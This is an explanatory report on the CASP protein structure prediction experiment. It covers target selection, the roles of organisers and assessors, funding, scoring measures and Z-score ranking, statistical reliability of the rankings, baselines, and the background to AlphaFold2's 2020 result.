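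No group predicted the third complex, H1225, well. The top score was 0.625, and even the best models had the wrong shape for the viral stretch, although this crystal had the sharpest data. DuBois considered several explanations in her account for Alexander and colleagues. Long antibody loops are hard to model, but this antibody had the shortest of the three, and its area of contact was about the same as in the others. It bound roughly a thousand times more weakly, though still tightly by ordinary standards. She concluded that the reason remained unclear. If the laboratory had offered only H1222 and H1223, the methods would have looked much better at modeling antibodies against this virus than they were.

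### Which molecules become targets

CASP targets are not a random sample of molecules. Laboratories study what interests them and what funders will pay for, and they solve only the structures of molecules that crystallise or hold still enough for cryo-EM. A protein that never settles into a fixed shape has no single structure to submit. The 2024 call for targets asked for "experimentally difficult targets where structure has nevertheless been obtained", which excludes every molecule that laboratories gave up on.

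This leaves gaps in the sample. Only 15 evaluation units in the last three rounds came from membrane proteins, which sit in the cell's outer layers and include many drug targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found them no harder to predict than other proteins, but warn that the number is small. They also found that accuracy depended little on how many related sequences a predictor could align, but very few targets had only a small number of such sequences. Both reassuring results therefore rest on few examples of the proteins in question. Among the nucleic acids in 2024, *Functional Relevance of CASP16 Nucleic Acid Predictions as Evaluated by Structure Providers* counts 37 single RNA targets and one of DNA.

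A few laboratories can also supply most of the targets in a category. Of the 66 entries containing RNA on CASP's 2026 list, at least 17 are introns or complexes that include one. Some of these are the same molecule at two stages of a reaction. An average score over such a list gives a lot of weight to one family of RNA.

Changes in laboratory technique also change the test. Cryo-EM can handle very large molecules, and in 2020 it supplied 13 per cent of the targets but 22 per cent of the evaluation units. Most weak results now come from large proteins. In 2024, 18 of the 21 evaluation units on which the best prediction scored below a GDT_TS of 90 came from targets of 500 residues or more. A continued shift towards cryo-EM could therefore lower average scores by itself.

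Laboratories send the structures they managed to solve, and the organisers add a second bias by preferring those that AlphaFold3 cannot model well.

### Running short of hard targets

A protein that would have made a good target in 2016 is of little use now, because several programs will predict its structure almost perfectly. In 2024 the assessors of single proteins found that, for every evaluation unit, at least one group had predicted the correct fold. Protein complexes still separate the entrants. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30 per cent of the targets as highly challenging, particularly antibodies bound to their antigens, and each group got only about a quarter of these right.

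Antibody complexes are therefore the targets the organisers most want, and in 2024 they had eight, counting those with nanobodies, which are smaller relatives of antibodies. The strongest group in that category did poorly on three of them, which gives a success rate of 63 per cent. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 24 to 91 per cent, so a modest improvement or decline in 2026 would not be detectable.

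For 2026, CASP made immune complexes a separate category and asked for a varied set of targets without close relatives. CASP acknowledges in its call for targets that this tighter focus has made good sets harder to obtain. Some other kinds of target on its list, such as membrane proteins and molecules with several shapes, are also difficult for laboratories. RNA targets have been easier to obtain. At one point in the 2026 season, CASP had released 35 RNA targets and 31 protein targets, not counting second releases.

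## Who sets the test, who sits it and who judges it?

Laboratories supply the hidden answers, and CASP divides the rest of the work among its organisers, predictors and assessors.

The five organisers CASP lists for 2026 are its founders, John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis, and Andriy Kryshtafovych, Torsten Schwede and Maya Topf. A centre at the University of California, Davis, handles all submissions and calculated scores, according to *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*. The 2026 assessors include Dawid Zyla of the University of Colorado, for immune complexes, and Janani Durairaj of the University of Basel, for drug-like ligands.

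### What the rules prevent

Assessors may not enter the part of the experiment they judge, because they would then have to rank their own models. Even a scrupulous assessor might favour a measure that happened to suit their own method, and the choice of measure can change an entrant's rank. *trRosettaRNA*, a paper by the developers of Yang-Server, reports that this automated entrant came ninth of 42 groups in the 2022 RNA category. The official ranking combined several measures of overall shape and local detail. On root-mean-square deviation alone, which the developers had mainly optimised for, Yang-Server came fifth. Both rankings are defensible, so someone without an entry should choose between them.

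The ban on contacting assessors matters because they can add new measures after the predictions arrive, and a predictor who could reach them then could lobby for a favourable one. Moult and his colleagues acknowledged after the first round that the assessment methods had evolved during the experiment, as assessors extended and modified the organisers' guidelines.

CASP lets its assessors change the scoring criteria, but where possible it also evaluates the results using the previous round's criteria, so that readers can see the effect of any change. For the 2020 round, CASP's *TS Analysis* gives rankings by GDT_TS alone and by the assessors' formula. A group that leads both rankings probably does not owe its position to the assessors' choice of formula.

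Entrants must also explain how they made their predictions, since a score alone doesn't help anyone improve a method. In 2026 CASP collected abstracts describing the methods in September and withheld the assessment until the end of November, which made it harder for entrants to invent a flattering explanation after seeing the official results.

Some groups supply no abstract despite the threat of no recognition. In 2024, 125 expert groups and 36 server groups submitted predictions for single proteins, but only 69 groups supplied an abstract, according to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*. Some laboratories enter several groups, so fewer teams may have failed to supply one than these numbers suggest.

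The scoring also penalises groups for the targets they miss. Without that rule, a group could raise its average by skipping the difficult proteins.

### When the assessors learn the names

Each entry carries a group number, and AlphaFold2 appears as group 427 in the 2020 results tables. Nick Grishin's team at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, which assessed predictions of single proteins in 2024, wrote that CASP invites assessors to evaluate performance "blindly".

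CASP's 2026 timetable gives no date for lifting this anonymity, but assessors must learn at least some of the identities before the conference. Grishin's team used the abstracts to sort groups by method and compare the results. CASP also planned to invite speakers in November from the groups with the most accurate models and the most interesting methods. On 27 November 2024, the team running a session on a flexible-protein challenge asked entrants to send their names, group numbers and a summary of their methods by 29 November, so that it could choose speakers for 4 December (CASP *Message Board*, 2025).

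Assessors probably calculate the scores without knowing whose predictions they are judging, then learn the names before interpreting the results. If so, anonymity protects the ranking from bias better than it protects decisions about which methods to praise and whom to invite to speak.

Group numbers also provide only weak anonymity in a small field. CASP's *Summary of prediction receiving status for servers at Prediction Center* publicly lists the servers by name and how many models were received from each for every target. The list does not show which model is whose, but an assessor who sees one group far ahead of the rest may well guess who it is.

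Anonymity matters little for calculating GDT_TS, because a program does it the same way for everyone. It matters more for decisions that assessors make after seeing the predictions. In 2024 Grishin's team scored two parts of a protein together only if most groups had placed them correctly relative to each other, and otherwise scored each part separately. This is reasonable if a flexible hinge joins the parts. But if only one group got a difficult arrangement right, it would gain nothing for that in those scores. An assessor who knew which group it was would have a reason, conscious or not, to decide differently.

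### Why every entry is public

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) report in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, their overview of the 2020 round, that CASP publishes all the models and analyses. The first round also put its predictions on a public file server. An entrant cannot withdraw a bad prediction after seeing the answer, and anyone who doubts the assessors can score the models again.

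A second analysis sometimes reaches a different result. The organisers, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, saw little link in 2024 between accuracy and the number of related sequences. The assessors, Grishin's team, found that predictions were better for proteins with more related sequences, though the relation was not linear. The organisers looked at 54 evaluation units and the assessors at 74, and they summarised the scores differently. Because the predicted models are public, a third party can check how much of the disagreement comes from those choices.

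Publishing results can also discourage groups from entering. A young group may not want a poor result under its name, and a company may not want customers to see one. For the 2018 round, CASP let groups apply to enter anonymously, to encourage newcomers and new methods. Anonymous groups still had to provide a method description that could be published without identifying them. CASP said it would name the top performers in a category even if they had entered anonymously.

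A group that entered anonymously could have kept quiet if it did badly and published a paper if it did well. CASP's policy therefore also treated any such paper as permission to disclose the group's results, so that readers could compare its claims with its scores.

CAGI, a similar series of blind tests in which entrants interpret genetic variation, faced the same problem. Many groups had asked for anonymity to avoid negative consequences, and CAGI's *Anonymity Policy* allowed it for most entrants in 2012. CAGI named the best performers and linked each group's anonymous entries, so outsiders could see when a method that did moderately well on one challenge had done poorly on another, without knowing who had built it.

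Under both policies, the public can see that a group failed but not which group it was. This seems a fair trade-off if it brings in entrants who would otherwise stay away, but it prevents readers from connecting a failed method with what its developers claim for it elsewhere.

### Second assessments

In some categories CASP has two teams judge the same predictions. For protein complexes, the second team comes from CAPRI, the Critical Assessment of PRedicted Interactions, which specialises in how proteins fit together. In 2020 CAPRI assessed only 12 of the 22 targets in this category. That year CASP also had two assessments of single-protein predictions.

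RNA-Puzzles, a blind challenge that Eric Westhof started in 2010, provides a second opinion on RNA predictions. *New prediction categories in CASP15* reports 22 evaluated puzzles up to 2021, with around ten regular participants. In 2022 Westhof, the Stanford biochemist Rhiju Das and the CASP organisers brought the series into CASP, where 25 research groups competed on 12 targets.

A second team of assessors can notice results that the main ranking obscures. In 2022 the RNA-Puzzles assessment found that Yang-Server, ninth overall, had made the most accurate models of two RNAs that bind proteins. Even these models were poor, with root-mean-square deviations of about 16 ångströms, so the distinction meant little.

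In 2024 Westhof's team assessed the RNA models using the RNA-Puzzles approach, while Das, Rachael Kretsch and their colleagues made a separate assessment. Both supported the organisers' conclusion about standard and irregular base pairs, which makes it less likely that the finding came from one team's choice of measure. For 2026, however, CASP lists a single RNA assessment team, Westhof and two researchers from Poznań. If no second team joined them, the category lost its second, independent assessment.

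In double assessment, even fully separate teams judge the same models against the same reference structures. If a laboratory's structure contains an error, or a predictor has seen it early, both assessments will be wrong in the same way.

### A small community

The rule against judging one's own work applies only to one part of one round, and the same people take different roles over several rounds.

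| | Organiser, founder or adviser | Assessor or co-author of an assessment | Entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhiju Das | Helped bring RNA into CASP, 2022 | RNA, 2022 and 2024 | Probably 2026 |
| Eric Westhof | Founded RNA-Puzzles, helped bring RNA into CASP | RNA, 2022, 2024 and 2026 | |
| Nick Grishin | Advisory board, 2026 | Single proteins, 2024 | |
| Andriy Kryshtafovych | Organiser | Single proteins, 2024 | |
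| Maya Topf | Organiser | RNA, 2022 | |
| John Jumper | Advisory board, 2026 | | AlphaFold2, 2020 |

Das appears to have entered in 2026, since several of that year's servers have names beginning with DASLAB. He did not judge RNA that year, so the rules would have allowed him to enter.

CASP separates organisers from assessors less strictly than it separates assessors from predictors. Topf, an organiser, co-authored the 2022 RNA assessment, *Assessment of three-dimensional RNA structure prediction in CASP15* (Das, Kretsch and colleagues, 2023). Das and Westhof, who also co-authored it, had proposed the RNA category and then judged its first round. People who create a category may want it to look worthwhile, though in this case they reported that deep learning was not yet working.

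Assessors also seem to feel free to disagree with the organisers. In 2024 CASP introduced several new challenges, including the stage that used MassiveFold's models. Grishin's team wrote that few groups had taken part, that the design had flaws, and that they had therefore learned little from the results. Kryshtafovych, an organiser, co-authored the paper. The assessors of protein complexes warned that some of the apparent improvement since 2022 might come from easier targets, and the organisers repeated the warning in their overview.

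Judges with no ties to the field would be hard to find. An assessor has to understand protein structures, know how the programs work and spend months on unglamorous comparisons, and most people who can do that either build prediction methods or work with someone who does. Moult and his colleagues wrote in 1995 of "us predictors" when describing how it felt to see the results. The practical danger is probably that an assessor will be reluctant to criticise somebody who could be judging them in two years, or will take for granted an assumption that the whole field shares. A falsified score is probably less of a danger because outsiders could detect it.

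Predictors also advise the organisers. The seven-member 2026 advisory board includes David Baker, whose group entered the 2022 RNA category, and John Jumper, who co-created AlphaFold2. Advisers could influence which problems CASP treats as important, and so whose methods look good, but they cannot change a measured structure. In mid-November 2026, CASP's page still listed Jumper at Google DeepMind, although he had announced in June that he was leaving for the AI company Anthropic, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*.

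DeepMind's technology plays a larger part in CASP than its staff do. Most entrants in 2024 used some version of AlphaFold, which also provided CASP's baselines and helped the organisers choose targets for 2026. A weakness shared by all versions could therefore affect the entries, the baselines and the choice of targets. Comparing predictions with laboratory measurements would still reveal the weakness if the organisers chose a target that it affected.

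### Who pays

CASP has had commercial funding since its first round. Most of that round's support came from American government bodies, including the Department of Energy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but the organisers also thanked two software companies, Biosym and MSI, for supporting the meeting. The entries included predictions made with both companies' modelling packages.

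CASP's main sponsor in recent years has been the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, part of the US National Institutes of Health. By September 2024 the organisers did not expect to pay for outstanding predictors to attend that year's conference, citing an "extremely tight funding situation". On 19 July 2025 CASP announced that it had run into funding difficulties and that Google DeepMind had made a "one-time unrestricted gift" to help it until it found longer-term support. The announcement did not give the amount. CASP's website still named the institute as its sponsor in November 2026, but it had carried the same line since at least 2018, so this doesn't show whether the grant had been renewed.

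DeepMind won the 2020 round, and its programs remained the standard against which CASP compared others. An organisation that may need a second gift has a reason to avoid offending the donor, even if it could spend the first gift as it liked. Companies that pay for the benchmarks that rank their own AI models raise the same concern.

The gift came more than four years after AlphaFold2's success and seven months after the 2024 results, so it cannot have influenced either. It came before the organisers announced the plan for 2026, but that plan concentrated on areas where deep learning had yet to succeed, and a test designed to flatter DeepMind would have favoured areas where it already did well.

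A company that expects to do well also needs a judge whom other people trust. Moult told Scientific American in August 2026 that DeepMind had picked protein structure because it could show clearly whether it had succeeded, and "not only show the world but genuinely show themselves". A compromised CASP would have been useless for that purpose. This protects the judge's independence to some extent, but a donor that feared an embarrassing result would have less reason to value it.

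By the time Moult spoke, DeepMind had dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team, so it has less at stake in future rankings and perhaps less reason to help pay for them.

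## How are predictions scored, and how far can the ranking be trusted?

A predicted structure can score well on one measure and poorly on another. Target H1258 in the 2024 round was a complex of LRRK2, a large human protein, with a smaller regulatory protein. Two groups from Jianyi Yang's laboratory left out most of LRRK2 and modelled only the 154 residues around the contact. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, they reproduced the contact far better than other groups but scored below average for the structure as a whole, because most of it was missing. Their model would suit a researcher trying to block the contact but not one studying the whole of LRRK2. Assessors therefore use several measures, and the ranking depends partly on which ones they choose and how they combine them.

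### Distances, neighbourhoods and contacts

The oldest of the common measures is the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD). A program lays the prediction over the reference structure in the position that makes the result as small as possible. If d₁ is the remaining distance between the predicted and measured positions of the first atom, and so on for N atoms, then

RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N)

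Root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) is measured in ångströms, and zero is a perfect match. Because it is sensitive to outliers, it can rank the worse of two predictions first. Suppose model A places each of 100 residues 3 ångströms from its correct position, while model B places 95 of them within half an ångström and the other five, which form a loose tail, 20 ångströms away. Model A's RMSD is 3.0 and model B's is about 4.5, so A looks better. But on GDT_TS, where higher is better, A scores 50 and B scores 95, and most biologists would choose B.

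The lDDT, or local distance difference test, doesn't require overlaying the prediction on the reference structure. A program lists the pairs of atoms that lie near each other in the reference, usually within 15 ångströms, and measures the same distances in the prediction. It finds the fraction of distances that agree to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and averages the four fractions. If two atoms are 6.0 ångströms apart in the reference and 7.3 in the prediction, the pair passes at 2 and 4 but fails at 0.5 and 1, so it scores 0.5. A wrongly bent hinge affects only the few distances that cross it, so a prediction can have a high lDDT even if its rigid parts are badly arranged.

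The interface contact score (ICS) for complexes is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted contacts that are real) and recall (the share of real contacts that the prediction includes):

ICS = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference has 50 contacts and the prediction has 40, of which 30 are real, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and the ICS is 0.67. If a model instead makes the interface between the chains far too large and predicts 200 contacts, including 45 of the 50 real ones, recall is 0.90 but precision is only 0.225. A plain average would give 0.56, whereas the ICS is 0.36. Predicted interfaces did tend to be too large for H1244, a nanobody complex that nobody predicted acceptably in 2024.

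Accurate contacts between proteins do not guarantee an accurate overall shape. Target T1270 consists of two rings of three identical proteins, with smaller contacts joining the rings. Many models scored about 0.6 out of 1 on DockQ, a combined measure of interface quality, but only about 0.5 on TM-score, which compares overall shapes. They had the contacts within each ring roughly right but those between the rings wrong.

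Assessors also have to keep easy contacts from inflating the scores. The chains of an antibody always join in much the same way, so the 2024 assessors scored only the contacts between an antibody and the molecule it binds. They also closed a loophole in CASP's usual software. When a prediction had more chains than the reference, the software picked the best-matching chains and ignored the rest, so a group could have put several alternative arrangements into a single model and received credit for the best. For targets where the number of chains could differ, the assessors compared the prediction with the reference and the reference with the prediction, and kept the lower score.

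### Why large proteins are split

Without separate evaluation units, one wrong hinge angle could sharply lower a group's score. A group might predict two rigid parts, of 150 and 100 residues, perfectly but get the angle between them wrong. If the overlay fits the larger part and leaves the smaller one more than 8 ångströms out of place throughout, GDT_TS is 60, whereas each part scored separately gets 100. Long structures can lose points even without a hinge, because a slight error in direction near one end moves everything beyond it.

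For the 2024 single-protein category, the assessors used four programs to divide proteins into compact domains, then merged domains when scoring them together barely changed the measured accuracy. In the main stage, this produced 74 scoring units from 42 targets, compared with the organisers' 54. *Boosting AlphaFold Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction through MSA Engineering*, a paper on the MULTICOM group's entries, counts 84 from 58 targets. Average scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

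Splitting the proteins hid very little, at least in 2024. The assessors checked by looking for contacts between domains and found 63 to 68, depending on which shape they used for two flexible proteins. Fifty were between domains in the same unit, so they still affected the scores. Of the rest, the assessors judged only two, both in target T1218, to be biologically meaningful and a fair test, and the best predictions got both right.

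### From scores to a ranking

Some targets are much harder than others, so a GDT_TS of 70 may be the best result on one and the worst on another. CASP deals with this by converting each score to a Z-score, which says how many standard deviations it lies above or below the average for that target. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* confirms the procedure that CASP sets out beneath its results tables:

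1. For each target, subtract the average score from each group's score and divide by the standard deviation.
2. Set aside any entry with a Z-score below −2.
3. Recalculate the average and standard deviation without those entries, and use them to work out new Z-scores.
4. Raise any Z-score below a floor to that floor, which is either −2 or 0. A missing prediction also receives the floor value.
5. Add up each group's Z-scores over all targets.

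The second pass stops one very low score from hiding the differences between the other groups. Suppose nine groups score 72, 74, 76 and so on up to 88, and a tenth scores 20. The average is 74 and the standard deviation is 18.7, so the best group has a Z-score of only 0.75 and the tenth has −2.9. Without the tenth score, the average is 80, the standard deviation is 5.2, and the best group's Z-score rises to 1.55. The tenth group's Z-score would now be −11.6, but the floor raises it to −2.

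Now take a target with only five groups:

| Score | 90 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-score | 1.82 | 0.17 | −0.25 | −0.66 | −1.08 |

The average is 68 and the standard deviation is 12.1. No group has a z-score below −2, so the second pass changes nothing. The winner's z-score of 1.82 adds as much to its total as eleven second-place finishes would.

If ten targets had this same pattern of scores, one group could win two and come third on the other eight, while another came second on all ten. With a floor of −2, both groups would total 1.66. With a floor of 0, the third places would count as zero, and the first group would win by 3.64 to 1.66. The zero floor favours a group that does very well on a few targets and is mediocre on the rest.

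Z-scores also enlarge small differences on easy targets. If the five groups had scored 94, 92, 91.5, 91 and 90.5, their Z-scores would have been the same, and a two-point lead would count as much as the earlier 20-point lead. On such targets the lead may well be smaller than the error in the reference structure.

For example, CASP's 2024 table of single-protein predictions, which uses GDT_TS alone, ranks the Wallner group 28th with a floor of −2 and sixth with a floor of 0. The group was one of the few to find the right shape for T1207, a difficult viral protein, and did relatively well on hard targets generally, but it lost nearly 26 points on its weaker results under the −2 floor. The assessors preferred that floor because it separated the groups better, and they argued that consistency matters now that most groups get most targets right.

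The penalty for missing targets can decide first place. In CASP's *Multimer Predictions Analysis*, a table that adds up six measures for complexes, KiharaLab leads with 15.36 when the floor is −2. The kozakovvajda group is 11th with 9.42, but it predicted only 34 of the 37 targets and lost two points for each of the other three. Average results on those three would have given it 15.42 and first place. It also comes first when the floor is 0.

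Averaging over only the targets each group attempted would avoid the penalty but cause a worse problem, because a group could rank first with very few predictions. In the single-protein table, the group with the highest average had predicted only one of 74 units. In *Analysis and evaluation of CASP16 protein monomer predictions*, a set of slides presented to entrants, the assessors Yuan, Zhang and colleagues advised, "want to win, please, please, predict all targets".

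A Z-score compares a group only with the other entrants, so it doesn't measure absolute quality. If every group improved by ten points, no Z-score would change. The score also depends on who enters. Several laboratories submit more than one version of their method, and each version counts towards the average and is ranked separately.

### Choosing the weights

For single proteins in 2024, the assessors calculated Z-scores on nine measures and combined them with these weights:

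| Measure | What it rewards | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GDT_HA | Backbone accuracy, with stricter cutoffs than GDT_TS | 1/6 |
| QSE | Accurate estimates by the group of its own errors | 1/6 |
| reLLG_const | Usefulness to a crystallographer solving the structure | 1/6 |
| SphGr | Accuracy within local spheres of several sizes | 1/8 |
| CAD_AA | Correct areas of contact between residues | 1/8 |
| lDDT | Correct distances between neighbouring atoms | 1/16 |
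| GDC_SC | Side chains in the right place | 1/16 |
| AL0_P | Share of residues lined up with the right part of the reference | 1/16 |
| MolProbity | Physically plausible geometry | 1/16 |

The assessors took some of the weights from earlier rounds and chose the others by judgement. To answer the criticism that the choice was arbitrary, they removed each measure in turn and found that the leading groups stayed largely the same. Most of the measures are strongly correlated, so dropping one loses little information.

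MolProbity is the exception. It checks a model for physically unlikely features, such as atoms that are too close together, without comparing it with the reference. The winning groups often did poorly on it, and giving it more weight would have changed the ranking considerably. The assessors kept the weight low, as their predecessors had in 2022, but urged entrants to pay more attention to physical validity. The experimental structures scored no better on MolProbity than the top tenth of predictions, which is some reason not to let it decide the winner.

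For complexes, the 2024 assessors gave their six measures equal weight, but they also had to decide how much each interface within a complex should count. Large interfaces are usually easier to predict, and small ones are more likely to be artefacts of the experiment, so the assessors compromised by weighting each interface by the logarithm of its size.

### Could a different set of targets reverse the order?

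CASP's 2000 round had only 14 targets for comparative modelling, in which predictors build on the structure of a related protein. In *Reliability of Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction Methods*, Marti-Renom, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2002) asked whether that was enough to rank the entrants. They scored each model by the average percentage of residues within 1, 2 and 3 ångströms of their correct positions, then compared the methods two at a time with a paired t-test.

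A paired test uses only the targets that both methods predicted, and works on the difference between their scores for each. If the average difference is D, the standard deviation of the differences is S and the number of shared targets is n, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true difference is

D ± t × S / √n

where t is about 2.2 for 14 targets and approaches 2 as the number grows. If the interval includes zero, the test cannot say which method is better.

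Marti-Renom and colleagues could not statistically separate the top eight methods. On average, a pair of these methods shared 12.7 targets and differed by 1.3 points, with a standard deviation of 4.6. Telling them apart would have taken 52 targets, or a gap at least twice as wide with only 14 targets. A published review of the round had said that team 126 kept its leading position in this category, but the test could not distinguish that team from 53 other methods. A second test, which did not assume that the differences were normally distributed, led to the same conclusions.

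Fourteen targets were enough to detect a large difference. The researchers included an imaginary method that copied the best template with a perfect alignment. It beat the top eight by an average of 12.3 points, and the test easily confirmed its lead. The rest of the 107 methods fell into three groups of roughly 62, 27 and 10, without clear boundaries between them. So the ranking was a useful guide to broad levels of skill, but its exact order was unreliable.

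If anything, the study may have found too many differences between methods. It compared as many as 5,671 pairs of methods, and with a 5 per cent error rate, about 280 of those comparisons would look significant even if all the methods were equally good. The study also used only one measure of quality, although the researchers argued that other reasonable measures were unlikely to separate the leaders.

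CASP has more targets now, but the leading groups are also closer together. Suppose two groups predict the same 54 evaluation units, and the per-unit difference in their GDT_TS scores has a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error of the average difference is 8/√54, or 1.09, and multiplying by 2.01 gives a 95% margin of error of 2.2 points. If one group averages 88.0 and the other 86.5, the true difference could plausibly range from 0.7 points in favour of the second group to 3.7 in favour of the first. An observed gap of less than about 2 points would therefore be indistinguishable from chance. Even a group that was truly 2.2 points better would show a statistically significant lead only about half the time. Detecting a true one-point gap that often would take roughly 250 units, or several rounds' worth.

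Pairing the scores by target makes the comparison much more precise. If scores vary from target to target with a standard deviation of 15 points because some proteins are harder than others, comparing the two averages without pairing would give a margin of error of 5.7 points.

### Bootstraps and related targets

Score differences between modern methods are often lopsided. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that public servers running AlphaFold3 and AlphaFold2 had the same median GDT_TS in 2024, but AlphaFold2 scored more than 10 points lower on seven targets, and its average was lower almost entirely because of these failures. A t-test assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, so it is not ideal for results like these.

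The assessors instead used a bootstrap, which needs no such assumption. For any two groups, a program takes the targets that both predicted and draws the same number at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some targets repeat and others are left out. It adds up each group's Z-scores on the new list, records which group is ahead, and repeats the process 1,000 times. If one group leads in nearly every list, its lead does not depend on a few lucky targets. If it leads in only 600, a different set of similar targets could easily have reversed the order.

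A bootstrap only resamples the targets CASP had, so it cannot be used to estimate how a group would do on a kind of protein that no laboratory supplied. It also makes the ranking look more certain than it is if targets resemble each other, as T1228 and T1239 did, the two proteins with the most evaluation units in 2024. The assessors reduced this problem by giving every target the same total weight, however many units it had.

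The problem is more serious in the assessors' main single-protein ranking. It combines 145 units from three stages of the experiment, but the 74 units of the middle stage include the same proteins as the other two stages. Groups predicted many of these proteins again with more information. The assessors describe resampling the targets that two groups have in common, but they mention no step to keep repeats of a protein together. Without such a step, the bootstrap would make leads in the combined ranking look more certain than they are.

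### First choice or best of five

Each group can submit up to five models of a target and marks one as its first choice. Assessors usually rank the groups twice, once by their first choices and once by their best models. The first-choice ranking is closer to practical use, because a researcher who doesn't know the answer has to rely on the method's own ordering to pick a model. The best-model ranking shows whether a method can produce the right answer at all.

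Ranking groups by the best of their five models rewards variety. If the GDT_TS scores of a group's five models for each target follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best will on average score almost 6 points higher than a typical one. A group that submits five nearly identical models gets no such bonus.

Most groups are poor at picking the best of their own models. Picking at random would succeed 20 per cent of the time, and for single proteins in 2024 many leading groups did only slightly better. PEZYFoldings did best, picking correctly for 30 of 74 units. For complexes, it picked its best model 58 per cent of the time, compared with less than 40 per cent for most of the leading groups and 25 per cent for AlphaFold3.

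The ranking therefore changes when only each group's first choice is scored. The Yang laboratory stayed first for single proteins, but the free public AlphaFold3 server rose to second place, and its results were not significantly worse than the winner's.

### Who won in 2024?

The ranking for single proteins is fairly clear. Three groups from the Yang laboratory took the top three places in the assessors' combined ranking, with a statistically significant lead over the others, and the same three lead CASP's GDT_TS table. Yang-Server, first in that table, ran without human intervention, whereas for much of CASP's history the best results came from groups that used expert judgement. The three groups' lead was narrow in practical terms, though. Each came within half a GDT_HA point of the best available model on only about a fifth of the units, and the assessors put "ranking" in quotation marks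 and added "with ties". The 2022 round was even closer, and *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) reported no single stand-out group.

For complexes, the winner depends on the rules:

| Ranking | Leader |
|---|---|
| Assessors, best of five, main stage | MULTICOM_AI |
| Assessors, best of five, all three stages | KiharaLab |
| CASP's table, floor of −2 | KiharaLab |
| CASP's table, floor of 0 | kozakovvajda |
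| Assessors, first choices, main stage | No significant difference among the top 20 |

The MULTICOM laboratory had four of the top five places in the assessors' main-stage ranking, but bootstrapping did not separate MULTICOM_AI from KiharaLab or kozakovvajda. In CASP's own table, which uses a slightly different set of targets and a simpler formula, MULTICOM_AI is 13th. KiharaLab ranked lower when the assessors used each group's first-choice prediction, apparently because it often guessed the wrong number of chains in the stage where groups were not told this number. The assessors concluded that there was no single winner. They thought this was mainly because nearly all the leading groups used some version of AlphaFold and improved on it in similar ways.

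In the immune complex category, Kozakovvajda's first choices were significantly better than every other group's, even with only eight targets. Most of the groups behind it were indistinguishable from one another, so the ranking is useful for identifying the winner but of little use for comparing the rest.

### What a baseline adds

A baseline is an entry from a standard, publicly available method, run with ordinary settings. The two main baselines in CASP in 2024 were AlphaFold3's public server and ColabFold, a free program that runs AlphaFold2. Comparing a group's results with these baselines shows how much its extra work achieved. In CASP's GDT_TS table, ColabFold's average Z-score is −0.007, so a person with no special expertise could match the average entrant on the units ColabFold attempted. The AlphaFold3 server ranks 13th in the same table and 10th in the one for complexes, with a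 Z-score floor of −2 in both.

A baseline that enters successive rounds can also show whether the targets have become easier. The figures below are averages over targets. The DockQ rows use first choices, and the complexes row leaves out immune complexes.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Single proteins: top group, GDT_HA | 71.6 | 77.4 |
| Single proteins: ColabFold | 64.7 | 72.2 |
| Complexes: top group, DockQ | 0.55 | 0.59 |
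| Complexes: ColabFold | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Immune complexes: top group, DockQ | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Immune complexes: ColabFold | 0.21 | 0.05 |

From 2022 to 2024, the best score for single proteins rose by almost 6 points, but the ColabFold baseline's score rose by 7.5, which suggests that the targets were easier. The assessors paired each 2024 unit with a 2022 unit on which ColabFold had done about equally well. On these matched units, the best predictions averaged 80.8 in 2022 and 81.0 in 2024, a difference well within chance. For immune complexes, the top score fell slightly but ColabFold's fell sharply, so the targets were harder and the field had probably improved.

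The evidence of progress on other complexes is mixed. On matched targets, the DockQ score of the best predictions rose from 0.67 in 2022 to 0.72 in 2024, but this gain could be due to chance (p = 0.29). A bootstrap comparison was more favourable, as very few resampled sets of 2022 targets of similar difficulty did as well as the 2024 set. The assessors concluded that progress was moderate. They also noted that more groups beat ColabFold in 2024, which by itself raises the best score because there are more good entries to choose from.

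ColabFold's developers updated its databases and moved to newer versions of AlphaFold2 between the two rounds, so it is not a perfectly fixed baseline. If these changes made it more accurate, the 2024 targets would look easier than they were, and the comparison would understate the field's progress.

A baseline must also use about as much computing as the entrants to show whether their methods are better. The AlphaFold3 server entry submitted five models per target, while some leading groups generated thousands and chose among them. The assessors of complexes warned that CASP was becoming a competition of computational scale. To test this for the immune complexes, they ran AlphaFold3 1,000 times on each target, producing 5,000 models to choose from. AlphaFold3's average DockQ was then about 0.27, still well below kozakovvajda's, so generating more models than the AlphaFold3 server does not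 fully explain that group's lead.

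## Why was AlphaFold2's result in 2020 believed?

In most CASP rounds, the leading groups score so closely that a different choice of targets or weights could change the winner. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold2 finished with a summed Z-score of 244.0 and the runner-up had about 92, a gap too large for any reasonable choice to reverse. Six months later, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) described a consensus in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that DeepMind had solved the structure prediction problem for single protein chains. They had assessed the predictions and had at one point wondered whether the winner was cheating.

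### The entries of 2018 and 2020

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 with AlphaFold, which unexpectedly came first. Lupas and colleagues call the result incremental because AlphaFold had the best model in only about a third of cases, though its lead was larger on harder targets. Other leading groups were also using deep learning by then. The best GDT_TS scores on hard targets rose that year from around 40 to over 60, and a score above 50 usually means the predicted fold is right.

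DeepMind's 2018 program used a neural network to predict the distances between residues, and a separate procedure to search for a shape that fitted them. For 2020, DeepMind built a single network that predicted atomic positions from the sequence, so that training could improve every part of the system at once.

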